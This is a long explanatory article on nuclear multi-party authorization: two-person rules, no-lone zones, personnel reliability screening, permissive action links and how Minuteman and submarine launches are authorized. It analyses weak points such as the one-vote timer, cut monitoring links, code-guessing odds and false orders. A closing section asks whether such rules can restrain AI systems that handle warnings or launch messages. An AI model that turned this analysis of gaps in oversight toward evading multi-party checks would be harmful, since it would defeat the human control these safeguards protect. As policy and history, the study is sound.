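# Two-person rules and permissive action links: multi-party authorization against unilateral seizure

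## What two-person rules and code locks are meant to prevent

Governments that own nuclear weapons rely on two main safeguards to keep anyone from using a weapon alone. The two-person rule requires at least two qualified people to be present wherever someone could get at a weapon, each able to detect the other's wrong acts. The permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock in or attached to the weapon. It prevents arming until someone enters the right code, which the people beside the weapon have to get from elsewhere. Both are kinds of multi-party authorization, in which an action cannot go ahead until two or more separate parties have approved it. Banks, factories and software firms use versions of the same idea.

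Two-person rules and code locks are meant to prevent unilateral seizure, in which one person, faction or machine takes control of a weapon or system without the consent of those entitled to refuse. If one officer can fire a missile alone, the decision is in practice his. The constitution may reserve it for a president, and the officer may face a court-martial for acting without orders, but neither physically prevents a launch. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study of US launch authority for the Federation of American Scientists, points out that crews cannot disarm or recall a ballistic missile once it has left.

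### Authority and ability

Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *The Finger on the Button*, compared how the nine nuclear-armed states would order and carry out a strike. Much of their comparison rests on a distinction between authority, the legal right to order an action, and ability, the physical power to carry it out. In most of the nine states, perhaps all, authority sits much higher in the chain of command than ability does. A president may order a strike but depends on a launch crew to fire the missiles, and the crew has no right to fire them on its own. Laws and oaths govern authority, but they do little to stop a crew that has already decided to disobey.

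Both safeguards divide the ability to use a nuclear weapon. A two-person rule divides it between people in the same place, so that neither can act alone and unseen. A code lock divides it between the people at the weapon and whoever holds the code. The lock can be on the warhead, or a coded switch on the missile or aircraft can prevent launch or release until a code arrives from outside.

The late Soviet system shows how far a state can separate the right to use nuclear weapons from the ability to use them. According to Bruce Blair, an American specialist on nuclear command whom Lewis and Tertrais quote, the president and the defence minister had the right, while the chief of the General Staff and the relevant commanders-in-chief together had the ability. On that description, the politicians could not launch without the generals, who could not lawfully launch on their own.

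States mean different things by a two-person rule. *Pressing the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais 2019), an article drawn from the same research, applies the term to two people who must act at the same moment or enter separate parts of a code, to an official who stands beside the person giving the order and verifies it, and to parallel chains of command for launchers and warheads. Every nuclear-armed state claims to have some version of the rule except North Korea, on which there is little information.

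Accounts of these arrangements are claims, because governments classify the arrangements and supply most of what outsiders know about them. The Nautilus Institute's *France*, a paper on French nuclear command, warns that historians have found several cases in which official accounts overstated how firmly central authorities controlled the ability to use weapons.

### Accident, insider, capture

A nuclear weapon can go off or go missing against its owner's wishes in three ways. An aircraft carrying it may crash or burn, an insider with legitimate access may misuse that access to try to set it off, or outsiders such as an allied host army, a rebel faction or a thief may capture it. US officials call the defences against all of these nuclear surety, meaning the safety, security and control measures that keep weapons from accidental or unauthorized use. The part of surety called "use control"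 permits authorized use while preventing or delaying unauthorized use. The *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013), the Department of Defense directive that sets policy for weapons in military hands, has separate standards for weapons in accidents, deliberate arming or launch without orders, inadvertent arming or launch, and physical security.

Protection against accidental detonation comes mainly from the weapon's design rather than from the second person or the secret code. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of its handbook on nuclear matters, describes a barrier around the parts needed for detonation, with a gateway called a stronglink. The stronglink opens only for one particular pattern of long and short electrical pulses, and any other pattern makes it lock up. Engineers choose a pattern that lightning or static electricity will not reproduce. A companion part,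 the weaklink, must be intact for the weapon to work, and it breaks early in a fire or crash, so the weapon is inoperable before the barrier fails. The chance of premature detonation must be no greater than one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million in any credible accident. Engineers can calculate such odds for fire and lightning, which are not deliberate, but nobody can calculate in the same way the odds that a trained technician will go looking for the correct signal.

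The two-person rule is meant to stop insiders, such as a technician who has a clearance, knows the routine and has a reason to be in the room. Fences and guards do little to stop such a person. The same handbook chapter calls the rule the most important aspect of procedural security. Both people must pass a reliability programme (background investigation, medical screening, continuing evaluation) and understand the task well enough to recognize a wrong or unauthorized step. The Department of Defense directive also bars people with access to information on how someone might bypass a weapon's protections from serving on a two-person team that could give them access to a weapon. Coded switches guard against insiders too, including a whole crew that agrees to act together, because US missile and bomber crews need a code transmitted from outside before they can launch or release weapons.

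Two custodians cannot stop an infantry company that overpowers them, however, and they offer no protection if both are disloyal. This was the first danger that PALs addressed, and it arose among allies. In the late 1950s and early 1960s the United States stationed nuclear warheads in Europe for use by other NATO armies. *N.A.T.O. Allies Have Nuclear Warheads*, a newspaper report of November 1965, relates that a congressional committee had expected to find the warheads under separate American lock and key. It learned that the Defense Department had mounted some of them on allied weapons, and it judged American control inadequate. That discovery led to pressure for stronger controls. A lock inside the weapon was attractive because it would keep working even if the American guard gave in or was disarmed.

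Even so, the official claims for these devices are modest. The Department of Defense manual chapter *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) says that PALs "delay" deliberate unauthorized acts, and the 2013 directive defines "prevent" as minimizing the possibility of an event, with no absolute assurance. A captor with enough time and skill might get past a lock, so some US weapons also have a command that lets their custodians disable them, or a system that destroys critical parts when it senses tampering, and security forces have orders to retake a lost weapon at once. The lock mainly provides time, which helps only if custodians or security forces use it to disable or retake the weapon.

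### The always/never dilemma

Every lock and every extra person adds a way for a weapon to fail when a government wants it to work. The message with the code may not get through, or the second officer may be dead. Peter Feaver, an American political scientist, named this the always/never dilemma. Weapons should always work when properly ordered and never work otherwise, but measures that serve one aim tend to weaken the other. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety* (2020), a statement of service doctrine, calls it the "usability paradox". An enemy must believe that the weapons are ready for rapid use, yet they must not be so usable that one person's act or a mechanical fault could set one off. The definition of surety in the 2013 directive also covers both aims, listing degraded weapon effectiveness as a failure alongside unauthorized detonation.

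Short warning times make the conflict sharper. According to the Congressional Research Service, missiles from Russia could arrive in around 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near the US coast in about half that. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes of that time to decide. A safeguard that takes a few minutes in peacetime could prevent retaliation during such an attack.

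This is the main reason that armed forces have resisted locks. A commander who expects the enemy to strike headquarters first will not want his weapons to depend on a code from there, and a unit near the front could lose its position while it waited for permission. In a brief note on the early US debates, Lewis and Tertrais put the Pentagon on the "always" side, along with Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles under General Curtis LeMay. They put the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that then made the weapons, on the "never" side, joined later by President Kennedy and his civilian advisers. They also count President Eisenhower among those who favoured "always", so the division was not strictly between soldiers and civilians. The submarine force was the last to receive devices that block a launch without a coded order from outside, around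 1997. Until then, the officers aboard, acting together, were able to launch without such an order.

It is hard to know how much tighter control would reduce deterrence. In *Pressing the Button*, Lewis and Tertrais report no evidence that adversaries find states with collective decision-making less credible than those that leave the choice to one leader. This somewhat weakens the military's case, but it concerns who decides, not whether a lock will open under attack, and adversaries seldom publish their private estimates of credibility.

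### Central and delegated control

How a government balances "always" against "never" shows in who can use its weapons from day to day. Feaver's article "Command and Control in Emerging Nuclear Nations" (1992) distinguishes two styles of command. Under assertive control, commanders in the field hold weapons that they cannot use until the central leadership sends a code or releases a vital component from separate storage. Under delegative control, they hold weapons that are ready to fire, and the government relies on their discipline. An enemy can paralyse an assertive system by killing the leaders or cutting their communications. A delegative system survives such an attack, but many more people could start a nuclear war by themselves.

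Writers who build on Feaver expect a state to move between the styles over time. A state whose forces an enemy could destroy in a first strike has reason to delegate the ability to use them, while a government that fears its own officers has reason to keep that ability to itself. States can also delegate authority. Lewis and Tertrais write that from 1957 to 1968 US commanders had predelegation, which is permission given in advance to use weapons, in this case if time was too short for a presidential decision or communications had failed. Such permission is of little use to a commander whose weapons are still locked, so a government that predelegates authority has a motive to hand over the ability to use the weapons as well.

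Vipin Narang, who studies the nuclear strategies of regional powers, thinks the two categories have become a hindrance. In *When and Why Cede Nuclear Authority*, a podcast segment from the Institute for Security and Technology, he argues that all states hand over the ability to use their weapons at some point, whatever they say about authority, and that the useful question is when. This seems right, and it matters for judging locks, because a PAL gives no protection once the troops have the code, however secure it was in a peacetime depot. An essay in War on the Rocks, a defence magazine, similarly criticizes US safeguards for concentrating on the period before a president first authorizes nuclear use. It argues that the danger of an unauthorized launch grows after a first limited strike, just when leaders most need to control escalation. Giles David Arceneaux, a political scientist, concludes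 that states make a crisis less stable when they hand the ability to use nuclear weapons to lower commanders early in it.

### How a US launch order reaches the crew

A US launch order would pass from president to crew roughly as follows, according to Knight-Boyle and to Lewis and Tertrais, who draw partly on former officials and partly on press reports. If satellites and radars detect an attack, commanders bring the president into an emergency conference; a president who wants to strike unprompted would have to contact a command centre himself. If he wants to discuss nuclear options, the duty officer in charge of the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon convenes a decision conference. The president hears advice, which he may ignore, and chooses a strike, usually from the "black book" of prepared options, which a military aide carries in a briefcase called the "football". The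 command centre asks him to prove his identity, and he replies with a code from a card called the "biscuit". Officers there turn his order into an Emergency Action Message, reportedly about 150 characters long, which they could send within about a minute. It contains the strike plan, the launch time, codes that authenticate the order and codes that unlock missiles and warheads. Each crew checks the message against a sealed card kept in a locked safe. If the codes match, the crew members unlock the weapons and launch by joint action; in a land-based missile centre, two officers turn keys together. Land-based missiles could leave as little as two minutes after the order arrives, and submarine missiles after about fifteen.

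In this sequence, authentication codes show that an order comes from someone entitled to give it, and enabling codes open locks. The "nuclear codes" on the president's card only establish his identity. No code registers a second official's agreement with the decision, because the president alone has the authority to make it. The safeguards below him divide the ability to carry out his order.

### From human insiders to AI systems

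These safeguards are designed around human behaviour. The two-person rule assumes that a disloyal officer usually has no accomplice, and that a colleague in the room will understand what he is doing and object. Code locks rely on the assumption that someone who lacks the code cannot easily get it from those who have it. So far, US policy on artificial intelligence has mostly aimed to keep people in these roles. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on nuclear command records a 2022 commitment to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. It also cites a policy statement in the defence act for fiscal year 2025 that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the validation of messages from command authorities and the requirement for positive human action to execute an order.

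The mention of validation is sensible. General Anthony Cotton, as head of the command that runs US nuclear forces, said it would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping a human in the loop. An AI system in that role may help produce the warning on which the president acts, or handle the messages that carry launch orders to a crew, even though it has no key to turn. Two officers can follow every step of their procedure and still launch on a false order if it reaches both by the same route. The same problem arises in non-nuclear military systems, power grids and the computers that run AI models, which often have fewer people and locks guarding them. This raises the question of whether a rule made for human insiders can also restrain an AI system.

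## How the two-person rule works at the weapon, the vault and the launch centre

The US Air Force, which looks after the country's land-based nuclear missiles and bomber weapons, publishes its two-person rule in an unclassified instruction. Outside writers often quote an older version, Air Force Instruction 91-104. The stated aim in its last edition, *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (U.S. Air Force, 2013), was to ensure that a lone individual "cannot perform" an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure on a weapon. In 2020 the Air Force folded that text into a longer instruction, DAFI 91-101, which it amended in 2022. The stated aim is now to "minimize and detect opportunities" for such acts (U.S. Air Force, 2020). The newer wording is more accurate, because a second person in the room can only notice a wrong act and step in, not make it physically impossible.

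The 2020 text still seems to be in force. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2023), a supplement for units in Europe and Africa, was based on it when the command there last revised the supplement in March 2024. The policy directive above the instruction, the Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons and Systems Surety* (2026), is more recent, so a new edition of the instruction may follow.

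### What makes two people a team

Two people count as a team only when their commander has authorized them and their supervisor has verified that they meet five conditions. Each must be certified as reliable, know the nuclear surety requirements of the task, be able to detect a wrong act promptly, have completed surety training, and be assigned to that particular job. People take the training before they start nuclear work and again every 15 months. It includes a closed-book test of at least 20 questions, and anyone who scores below 80 per cent must retrain and sit a different test. A team member who sees the other doing something wrong must act immediately to stop it and then report it.

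The ability to detect a wrong act matters most, because a partner who lacks it adds no check. Suppose a technician is replacing a part in a warhead and the only other person present is a crane operator. The crane operator may be loyal, sober and alert, but he couldn't tell the repair from sabotage, because either way he would see someone with the right tools working on the right weapon.

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), the manual on who may work with nuclear weapons, defines "technical knowledge" as enough knowledge to do something harmful to a weapon, such as arming it, in a way that normal monitoring could miss. It defines "access" as the opportunity to tamper, which a person does not have while observed by certified colleagues who can detect unauthorized actions. By these definitions, the technician beside the crane operator has access,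 even though two people are at the weapon.

The rules also bar anyone with inside information on bypassing a weapon's protections from serving as a partner. But an experienced technician's thorough knowledge of the correct procedure surely overlaps with knowledge of how to get around it.

A second person adds little protection if both people have the same weakness. The Air Force forbids pairing two people who hold only interim certification, which means that their background investigations are unfinished. The guard who controls entry to an area cannot count as the partner of someone inside it. For simulated launches, maintenance teams disconnect a real missile so that it cannot ignite. Because a mistake could launch the missile, the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) requires two people who took no part in that work to check, among other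 things, that the ignition cable is off and capped and that the safing pins are in.

### No-lone zones and the emergency exception

A no-lone zone is an area that nobody may occupy alone, such as a launch centre or the space around a loaded aircraft. Units mark the zone at its internal entry points but may not put up signs outside, because these would show an intruder where to look. Someone who does not qualify for a team, such as a visiting electrician, may enter only to do a specific task and only with a qualified pair as escort.

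The two-person rule lets team members work far apart, or briefly lose sight of each other, where constant observation would be unsafe or physically impossible. If three people are in the zone, one may go alone into a lavatory, as long as it gives no access to a weapon. A violation occurs when a lone person has had the chance to tamper with a weapon, even if that person touched nothing, and anyone who detects a violation must report it.

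In an emergency that immediately threatens people's safety or a weapon's security, the U.S. Air Force lets a unit depart from the two-person rule, but the unit must report it. War exercises do not count as emergencies. The exception does not cover firing. If it did, an officer could launch alone by declaring an emergency. The Air Force's missile rules, which also apply in wartime, forbid anyone to use a weapon without a valid, authenticated order, whatever else has gone wrong.

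Some places, such as the cockpit of a single-seat aircraft, have no room for a second person. The U.S. Air Force bars pilots with interim certification from flying single-seat aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons, which implies that fully certified pilots may do so. Any physical check on a pilot flying alone has to come from a lock.

### Vaults, seals and split combinations

The Air Force lets units use locks and alarms instead of a two-person watch to protect "critical components", a certified list of parts that includes missile guidance sets and the panels from which crews launch. A unit may leave these parts unattended in a reinforced concrete vault or an approved container inside a no-lone zone. Every entrance needs either two padlocks that no single person can open or one lock that takes two separate combinations. Detectors must cover the doors, movement inside and every opening larger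 than 96 square inches, and must signal a remote post that is always staffed.

The two combinations are an example of split knowledge, which means dividing a code so that no one person knows all of it. The Air Force uses the same method during some maintenance on launch centres. Once the crews have removed the critical components, one qualified person may watch the access door alone if it has two combination locks. In one arrangement, the watcher knows one combination and the maintenance team knows the other. The team also fits a numbered seal and checks its number with an office elsewhere. In the other arrangement, the watcher knows neither combination, and the team's members split the two between them.

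Seals go on equipment that people have to work beside every day. Only a two-person team may fit them, and the stock must be kept by people who do not install them. In a launch centre, a team inspects the seals on the launch panel and related equipment at each change of crew, or every 24 hours if the crew has not changed. A seal shows the next team that someone has opened the equipment, but does not prevent it. Seals are therefore much more useful against an insider whose plan takes several shifts than against one who needs only a few minutes.

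### The Personnel Reliability Program

The Personnel Reliability Program (the Air Force now adds "Assurance" to the name) determines who may serve as one of the two people. A certifying official judges each candidate and must have regular contact with the people he certifies. He reviews the personnel file and the results of the background investigation, consults a medical officer about the health records, and interviews the candidate in person. Drug testing is compulsory.

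The Department of Defense manual divides the posts into two grades. "Critical" posts include missile crews, bomber crews, technicians with both access and technical knowledge, and people who handle launch codes. People in these posts normally need eligibility for Top Secret information. "Controlled" posts include most guards, along with crane operators and others who have access but no technical knowledge. These posts require only Secret eligibility.

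People stay certified only while the certifying official remains satisfied that they are reliable. The official monitors their behaviour on and off duty, and they must report anything about themselves or their colleagues that might affect reliability. Debt, heavy drinking, a bereavement or a new prescription can prompt a review. Investigators repeat the background check every five years, and holders of certain command-and-control posts face random polygraph tests.

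The official can suspend someone for up to three months at a time, and a year in all, without starting to decertify them. He always suspends a person suspected of suicidal behaviour until they have had a mental health assessment. If someone no longer meets the standard, the official decertifies them. They receive written reasons within 15 working days, and a superior reviews the decision. The official must decertify someone for certain findings, including drug trafficking, severe substance use disorder and any past use of a drug that could cause flashbacks. He can also decertify someone solely because he has lost confidence in them.

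The programme relies heavily on people reporting their own troubles to the official who can take them off the job, so those with the most to hide have the most reason to keep quiet. It also seems better at finding people who are unstable than people acting on principle. The manual does require allegiance to the United States, but most of its warning signs concern money, drink, drugs, crime and mental health. A calm and solvent officer who had decided on principle to seize a weapon might show none of them.

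### A Minuteman launch, step by step

Two officers staff each launch centre for Minuteman III, the US land-based nuclear missile, but they do not watch each other all the time. One may sleep while the other keeps watch, because the means of checking an order are locked in a safe and there are seals on the launch equipment. Both must be awake and able to detect an unauthorized act whenever the safe is open, codes may have leaked, a seal looks doubtful, the blast door is unsecured or a visitor is in the room. As an exception, the U.S. Air Force lets a few senior commanders visit while one officer sleeps. A visiting commander must be reliability-certified, be the squadron's only visitor, and have had no access to studies of unauthorized launch or knowledge of the current unlock values.

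When a launch message arrives, the officers open the safe together. It has two locks, and each officer can open only one. The safe holds the sealed authenticators, the cards they use to check the message. Both officers must authenticate the order before either begins the next step.

The crew then "enables" the missiles with the unlock code from the order. In *The myth of the big red button*, Wiese quotes an Air Force code controller who likens this to cocking a pistol. According to *Mad Fiction*, Blair's 2014 review of a book on nuclear accidents, the crew also keys in a war plan number from the message, and the missiles select the matching targets from those already in their memory.

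The key turn is the last step. In the familiar description, each officer has a key, and the two keyholes are too far apart for one person to reach both. Wiese, writing for the public affairs office of a missile wing, describes one key and three "cooperative launch switches", which the two officers must turn simultaneously, using all four hands. In either layout, an officer who has got hold of his partner's key still can't launch unless he forces or tricks his partner into turning the controls with him.

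### Five launch centres and fifty missiles

Even then, no missile launches immediately, because the two officers have cast only one "launch vote". Five launch centres share control of a squadron of fifty missiles, and a second vote from another centre launches them immediately. An immediate launch therefore takes four officers in two separate places. This looks like a threshold scheme, in which any k of n key holders can act but fewer cannot, with the launch centres as key holders, k = 2 and n = 5.

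One crew's vote can also be enough to launch a squadron, an exception the code controller left out when telling Wiese that "one crew can't launch by themselves." Blair, who served in an airborne command post unit of Strategic Air Command in the early 1970s, writes that a single vote starts a timer. When it runs out, at least thirty minutes later, the whole squadron launches unless another surviving crew has vetoed the vote. An earlier version of the system let a crew set the timer itself. U.S. Air Force rules support Blair on the main point, setting a 30-minute minimum for the "one-vote timer" so that the other centres have time to recognize and inhibit a single launch command.

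The timer is meant for the aftermath of an attack. If enemy warheads had destroyed four of the five centres, a strict two-vote rule would prevent the last crew from carrying out a valid launch order. With the timer, that crew can launch after half an hour. In effect, thirty minutes without an objection counts as consent, on the assumption that crews who do not object either agree with the launch or have been killed.

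In peacetime this should still be strong protection. Crews must begin to inhibit a launch as soon as they see signs of an unauthorized command, and any one of the four other centres can veto a launch vote from a single centre. Two disloyal officers would need the unlock code, and would also have to win over a second crew or keep all four other crews from objecting for half an hour. According to Wiese, however, several centres together can override one that tries to stop an authorized launch. This override would presumably also help two disloyal crews against a loyal one.

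Much therefore depends on whether the other centres can see a launch attempt and respond. The Air Force normally requires at least two centres to be able to monitor and inhibit every missile in the squadron. If one centre could launch a missile and no other could stop it, someone has to lock that missile's safety switch by hand or insert safing pins. This works for a gradual breakdown, but a conspirator who cut the links on purpose might need only the half hour, and a maintenance team could easily take longer to reach a remote silo.

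When a squadron has only one working launch centre left, the U.S. Air Force tightens the rules there. Both officers must stay awake, and their launch panel may hold only the code that inhibits a launch, so they can block a launch but not start one. The panels that can launch missiles stay at the main base under two-person control. At higher states of readiness, the Air Force may send these panels to the centre, but then two full crews must serve there together, and both crews must authenticate an order before anyone acts on it. A launch then requires the consent of four officers again, although all four are in the same room.

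The rules leave a gap when forces are already at an advanced state of readiness. If the squadron is then reduced to one centre, its crew need not erase the launch codes, and the four-officer arrangement should begin "as soon as situation permits". Until a second crew arrives, two officers may hold working launch codes with no other centre able to veto them. The Air Force accepts this weaker protection so that the missiles remain usable.

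Another timer provides for the loss of every ground crew. An aircraft with launch equipment can also command the missiles, but the launch centres normally block its commands. Crews must not let a "hold-off" timer reach zero without authorization. If all the crews were dead, the timer would presumably run down and the missiles would start accepting commands from the air.

### Submarines

A submarine on patrol has no neighbouring crew to cast a second vote or veto a launch, so all the checks have to be on board. In the usual published account, the captain and the executive officer, his second in command, must agree that the order is valid, and the weapons officer must also confirm it. Each key holder's key is kept in a safe that only he can open. Some other safes have combinations that nobody aboard knows until they arrive with the launch order.

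Many more people have to do their jobs before the submarine can launch a missile. The crew must bring it to launch depth and hold it there while the missile technicians prepare the weapons. Blair estimates that just spinning up the missiles' gyroscopes takes twelve minutes. A captain acting alone would need dozens of sailors to keep working without asking questions, and any of several specialists could stop him by refusing.

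Requiring more people does not always give more protection, however. Everyone whose cooperation a submarine captain needs is under his command, in the same hull, and hears about the outside world largely through the same radio room, so a persuasive captain might persuade the whole crew. A Minuteman launch takes fewer people, but the second crew is in another centre, takes no orders from the first, and receives the message for itself. A missile officer would therefore still have to persuade people in another centre.

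Both systems are weaker against a false order than against a disloyal officer. Blair reports that in the 1990s a classified Pentagon investigation found an electronic flaw that could have let hackers remotely operate the main radio transmitter used to send launch orders to submarines in the Atlantic. He does not explain how they would have obtained codes to match the crews' authenticators, so the flaw might not have been enough to cause a launch. The Navy still changed its procedures so that crews would not immediately carry out an unexpected launch order.

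The Air Force did not give its Minuteman crews the same pause, Blair adds, because their missiles might be lost if they delayed during a surprise attack. The two-vote rule would not make up for the missing pause, because a convincing false order could reach every crew in the squadron. That would be a common-cause failure, in which a single flaw defeats several safeguards at once.

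## How permissive action links keep the code away from the weapon

The checks in a Minuteman launch centre depend on the crew serving the country that owns the missiles. But in 1960, allied forces in Europe had many American nuclear weapons on their own aircraft and missiles. That November and December, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the nuclear weapons programme, inspected 15 weapon sites in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, went with them.

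Decades later, Agnew described one airbase to the makers of a film for Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of US weapons. Burr (2014) retells his account in *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety*. German fighter-bombers stood loaded with American bombs, and the German pilots had virtual control of them. Agnew asked the young American soldier on guard what he would do if the pilots ran out to take off and nobody had told him it was all right. The soldier was unsure, so Agnew advised him to shoot at the bombs. In another published version, the soldier says he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew tells him to shoot the bomb instead.

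The details are hazy, but Representative Chet Holifield described much the same arrangement in September 1962, at a closed session of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), which he chaired. He told General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that it had been "just a token custody on our part". US law required the country to keep possession of its weapons, and Holifield warned that custody was becoming an "illegal fiction". He worried about spies, saboteurs, unstable host governments and what he called a "Colonel's Revolt".

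During the trip Agnew had suggested an electronic device with a master control in American hands, and the laboratories started work on it soon afterwards. A Los Alamos memo of January 1961 describes a small coded receiver deep inside the weapon, with a cable running to a connector that the crew could reach. The receiver would interrupt the arming circuits until the right signal came through the cable. The devices were first called Prescribed Action Links, the name that *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) uses for the earliest work, although some accounts have "proscribed" instead. Officials changed the word to "permissive" because they hoped the armed forces would find it less offensive.

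President Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending more weapons to NATO allies until plans for the locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified records. When the shipments resumed, one of Kennedy's conditions was that the locks get top priority, starting with the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey.

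### Kennedy's order of June 1962

Kennedy asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, how quickly the government could fit locks to the weapons overseas, and at what cost. Wiesner's reply is attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), usually called NSAM 160. It gives four possible aims, in rising order of technical difficulty:

1. to guard against an "individual psychotic";
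2. to meet the legal and political requirements of US control;
3. to prevent unauthorized use by American or allied troops during high tension or combat;
4. to make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that had seized it.

The National Security Archive quotes blunter wording for two of these aims, "an Ally Seizing a Weapon" and "a Psychotic Attempt to Fire One". Wiesner thought existing measures already gave some protection against a psychotic. He did not think any lock could fully protect a seized weapon until engineers also found a way to make the weapon destroy itself when someone tried to bypass the lock.

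The Atomic Energy Commission estimated the cost of five programmes. The smallest covered only the Jupiter warheads and the bombs on allied alert aircraft, and would have cost about $3 million and finished in June 1963. The largest covered every weapon assigned to NATO, including American weapons in Britain and on aircraft carriers in European waters, and would have cost about $23 million and finished by August 1964. Kennedy chose the largest on 6 June 1962. *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part II* (National Security Archive, reprinted by OpEdNews) suggests that officials may have ruled out the smallest because it seemed unfair to the allies. Some histories say that the whole conversion was complete by September 1962, but that can't be right, because Holifield's committee was still discussing the funding request that month.

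Wiesner admitted the equipment left "something to be desired", but it was ready to install. Bombs and longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that opened to a preset number. Some bombs were hard to fit with this lock, so as a stopgap they would get a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug, a part the weapon needed to work. For these bombs, and for short-range missiles and eight-inch artillery shells, custodians would keep the plugs in self-destructing safes. The Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon small enough for infantry to fire, got no lock because the available ones were too heavy for it.

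### The parts of the lock

A PAL interrupts a weapon's arming process. The right code removes the interruption but does not set off the weapon, because the crew must still send the signal that opens the stronglink. Elliott (2005), in *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control*, explains that many weapons also contain sensors that must register the motions of a real flight, such as a missile's acceleration or a bomb's fall from a set height. Someone who had stolen both a missile warhead and its code would still have to reproduce the motions of its flight.

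On early missile warheads, crews entered the code through a portable box plugged into the weapon. For bombs, engineers then designed a version that aircrews could operate from the cockpit. The bomb could then stay locked until shortly before release, so a pilot waiting on a runway no longer needed a usable weapon.

The first electromechanical PALs allowed unlimited attempts at the code. Elliott infers that their designers expected the weapons to stay in fairly safe hands, where a rogue officer would not have time to try every number. Later locks stop responding after a limited number of tries, and some then disable the weapon, which must go back to the factory. This works well against theft, but it makes the weapon less certain to work when its use is authorized, the "always" side of the always/never dilemma, because a frightened crew that kept mistyping a valid code could disable its own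 weapon.

Later locks also recognize several codes. The US Department of State's *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975), a short list of the devices then in use, describes one model with six unlock codes, any of which would allow arming. Headquarters can give a group of weapons the same code and release that group with one message. If every weapon in Europe had the same code, anyone who overheard an order to one artillery battalion could unlock the rest of the stockpile. Other codes let custodians disable a weapon, or let crews train on a real one, which responds as if unlocked but stays locked.

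Custodians can also change the code, or rekey the weapon, and they seem to do so at regular intervals. Rekeying limits the damage when someone steals or leaks a code, and it lets the government take back control after a crisis in which it has handed codes out. A purely mechanical lock offers much less of these benefits because someone has to visit the weapon and reset it by hand.

The self-destruction feature that Wiesner wanted took longer to develop. In 1961, engineers at the Livermore weapons laboratory began working on a way to make a weapon unusable if anyone tampered with its lock, and by 1964 they had shown it was possible. Newer weapons have a protective skin around the PAL or the whole weapon, and piercing it irreparably damages the weapon. The mechanism is secret, but published accounts describe a violent method and a quieter one that breaks internal parts.

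Peter Stein and Peter Feaver, in a 1987 study of nuclear control, reported a belief among specialists that even a thief with a full set of drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not detonate such a weapon without the code. Officials have claimed less. Admiral Gerald Miller told Congress in 1976 that PALs "reduce the probability" of an unauthorized detonation, and the Pentagon promised only delay in its 1996 manual. Part of the difference is that Stein and Feaver were describing the best locks, while the officials were describing all PALs, including some fairly crude ones. Nobody has published test results, so outsiders cannot verify the stronger claim.

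### Categories A to F

US engineers sort PALs into lettered categories. Published lists run from A to F but have no E, and they disagree on several points.

| Lock | Code length | Main features | Where accounts differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | 3 to 5 digits | Blocks a socket, a circuit or access to the arming controls; later versions let two people each hold part of the combination | US Department of State gives five digits; others give three, then four |
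| Category A | 4 digits | Electromechanical switch for missiles; code entered through a portable box | Some accounts give five digits |
| Category B | 4 digits | Cockpit control, relocking and rekeying | Elliott credits B with limited tries; others credit only its later models |
| Category C | 6 digits | Limited tries | Most lists omit it, and it may be a late form of B |
| Category D | 6 digits | Several unlock codes, training codes and disabling | Elliott dates its arrival to the 1980s; other evidence may point earlier |
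| Category F | 12 digits | As D, with a longer code | Some accounts say its codes can also set the size of the explosion; others say this of D |

The State Department list does not settle when Category D was introduced because the list's own date is unreliable. An online catalogue dates the list to 1975, but the text mentions the Department of Energy, which was created in 1977.

Elliott's table of the stockpile as of about 2005 lists Category F locks on three versions of the B61 bomb for fighter aircraft, and Category D locks on the bombs and cruise missiles for long-range bombers. It lists the locks for warheads on land-based and submarine-launched ballistic missiles as "unknown". If the table is right, the longest codes were on the type of bomb that the United States kept at allied bases, where the worry about seizure first arose.

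A simple calculation shows what the extra digits do. Suppose that a lock allows ten tries (an invented figure, since the real limits are secret) and that the code is random. The chance of guessing it is ten divided by the number of possible codes:

- four digits: 10 in 10,000, or 1 in 1,000;
- six digits: 10 in 1,000,000, or 1 in 100,000;
- twelve digits: 10 in 1,000,000,000,000, or 1 in 100 billion.

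Extra valid codes make guessing easier. If any of six codes will open a six-digit lock, ten tries have about a 1 in 17,000 chance of success. A limit on tries matters most for short codes. Without one, someone taking ten seconds a try could run through every four-digit code in about 28 hours, but every twelve-digit code would take more than 300,000 years.

All of this assumes that nobody has chosen an easily remembered code, because a thief who suspected one could guess it in fewer than ten tries. According to Blair, the Air Force set the Minuteman unlock code to all zeros, but the Air Force disputes this.

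### Coded switches on bombers, missiles and submarines

Official papers do not clearly distinguish PALs from coded switches, and the State Department list defines PALs as "coded switches". The difference matters most after a theft, because a PAL goes with the bomb or warhead, while a coded switch stays on the aircraft, missile or submarine and no longer protects a warhead once someone removes it.

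When the B-1 bomber had a nuclear role, it used both PALs and a separate coded switch. Its designers left out the cockpit control for PALs, apparently to save money, so ground crews had to unlock the bombs before an alert aircraft took off. After that, the coded switch was the only lock preventing the crew from carrying out a nuclear attack, and they could not open it until they received a code by radio.

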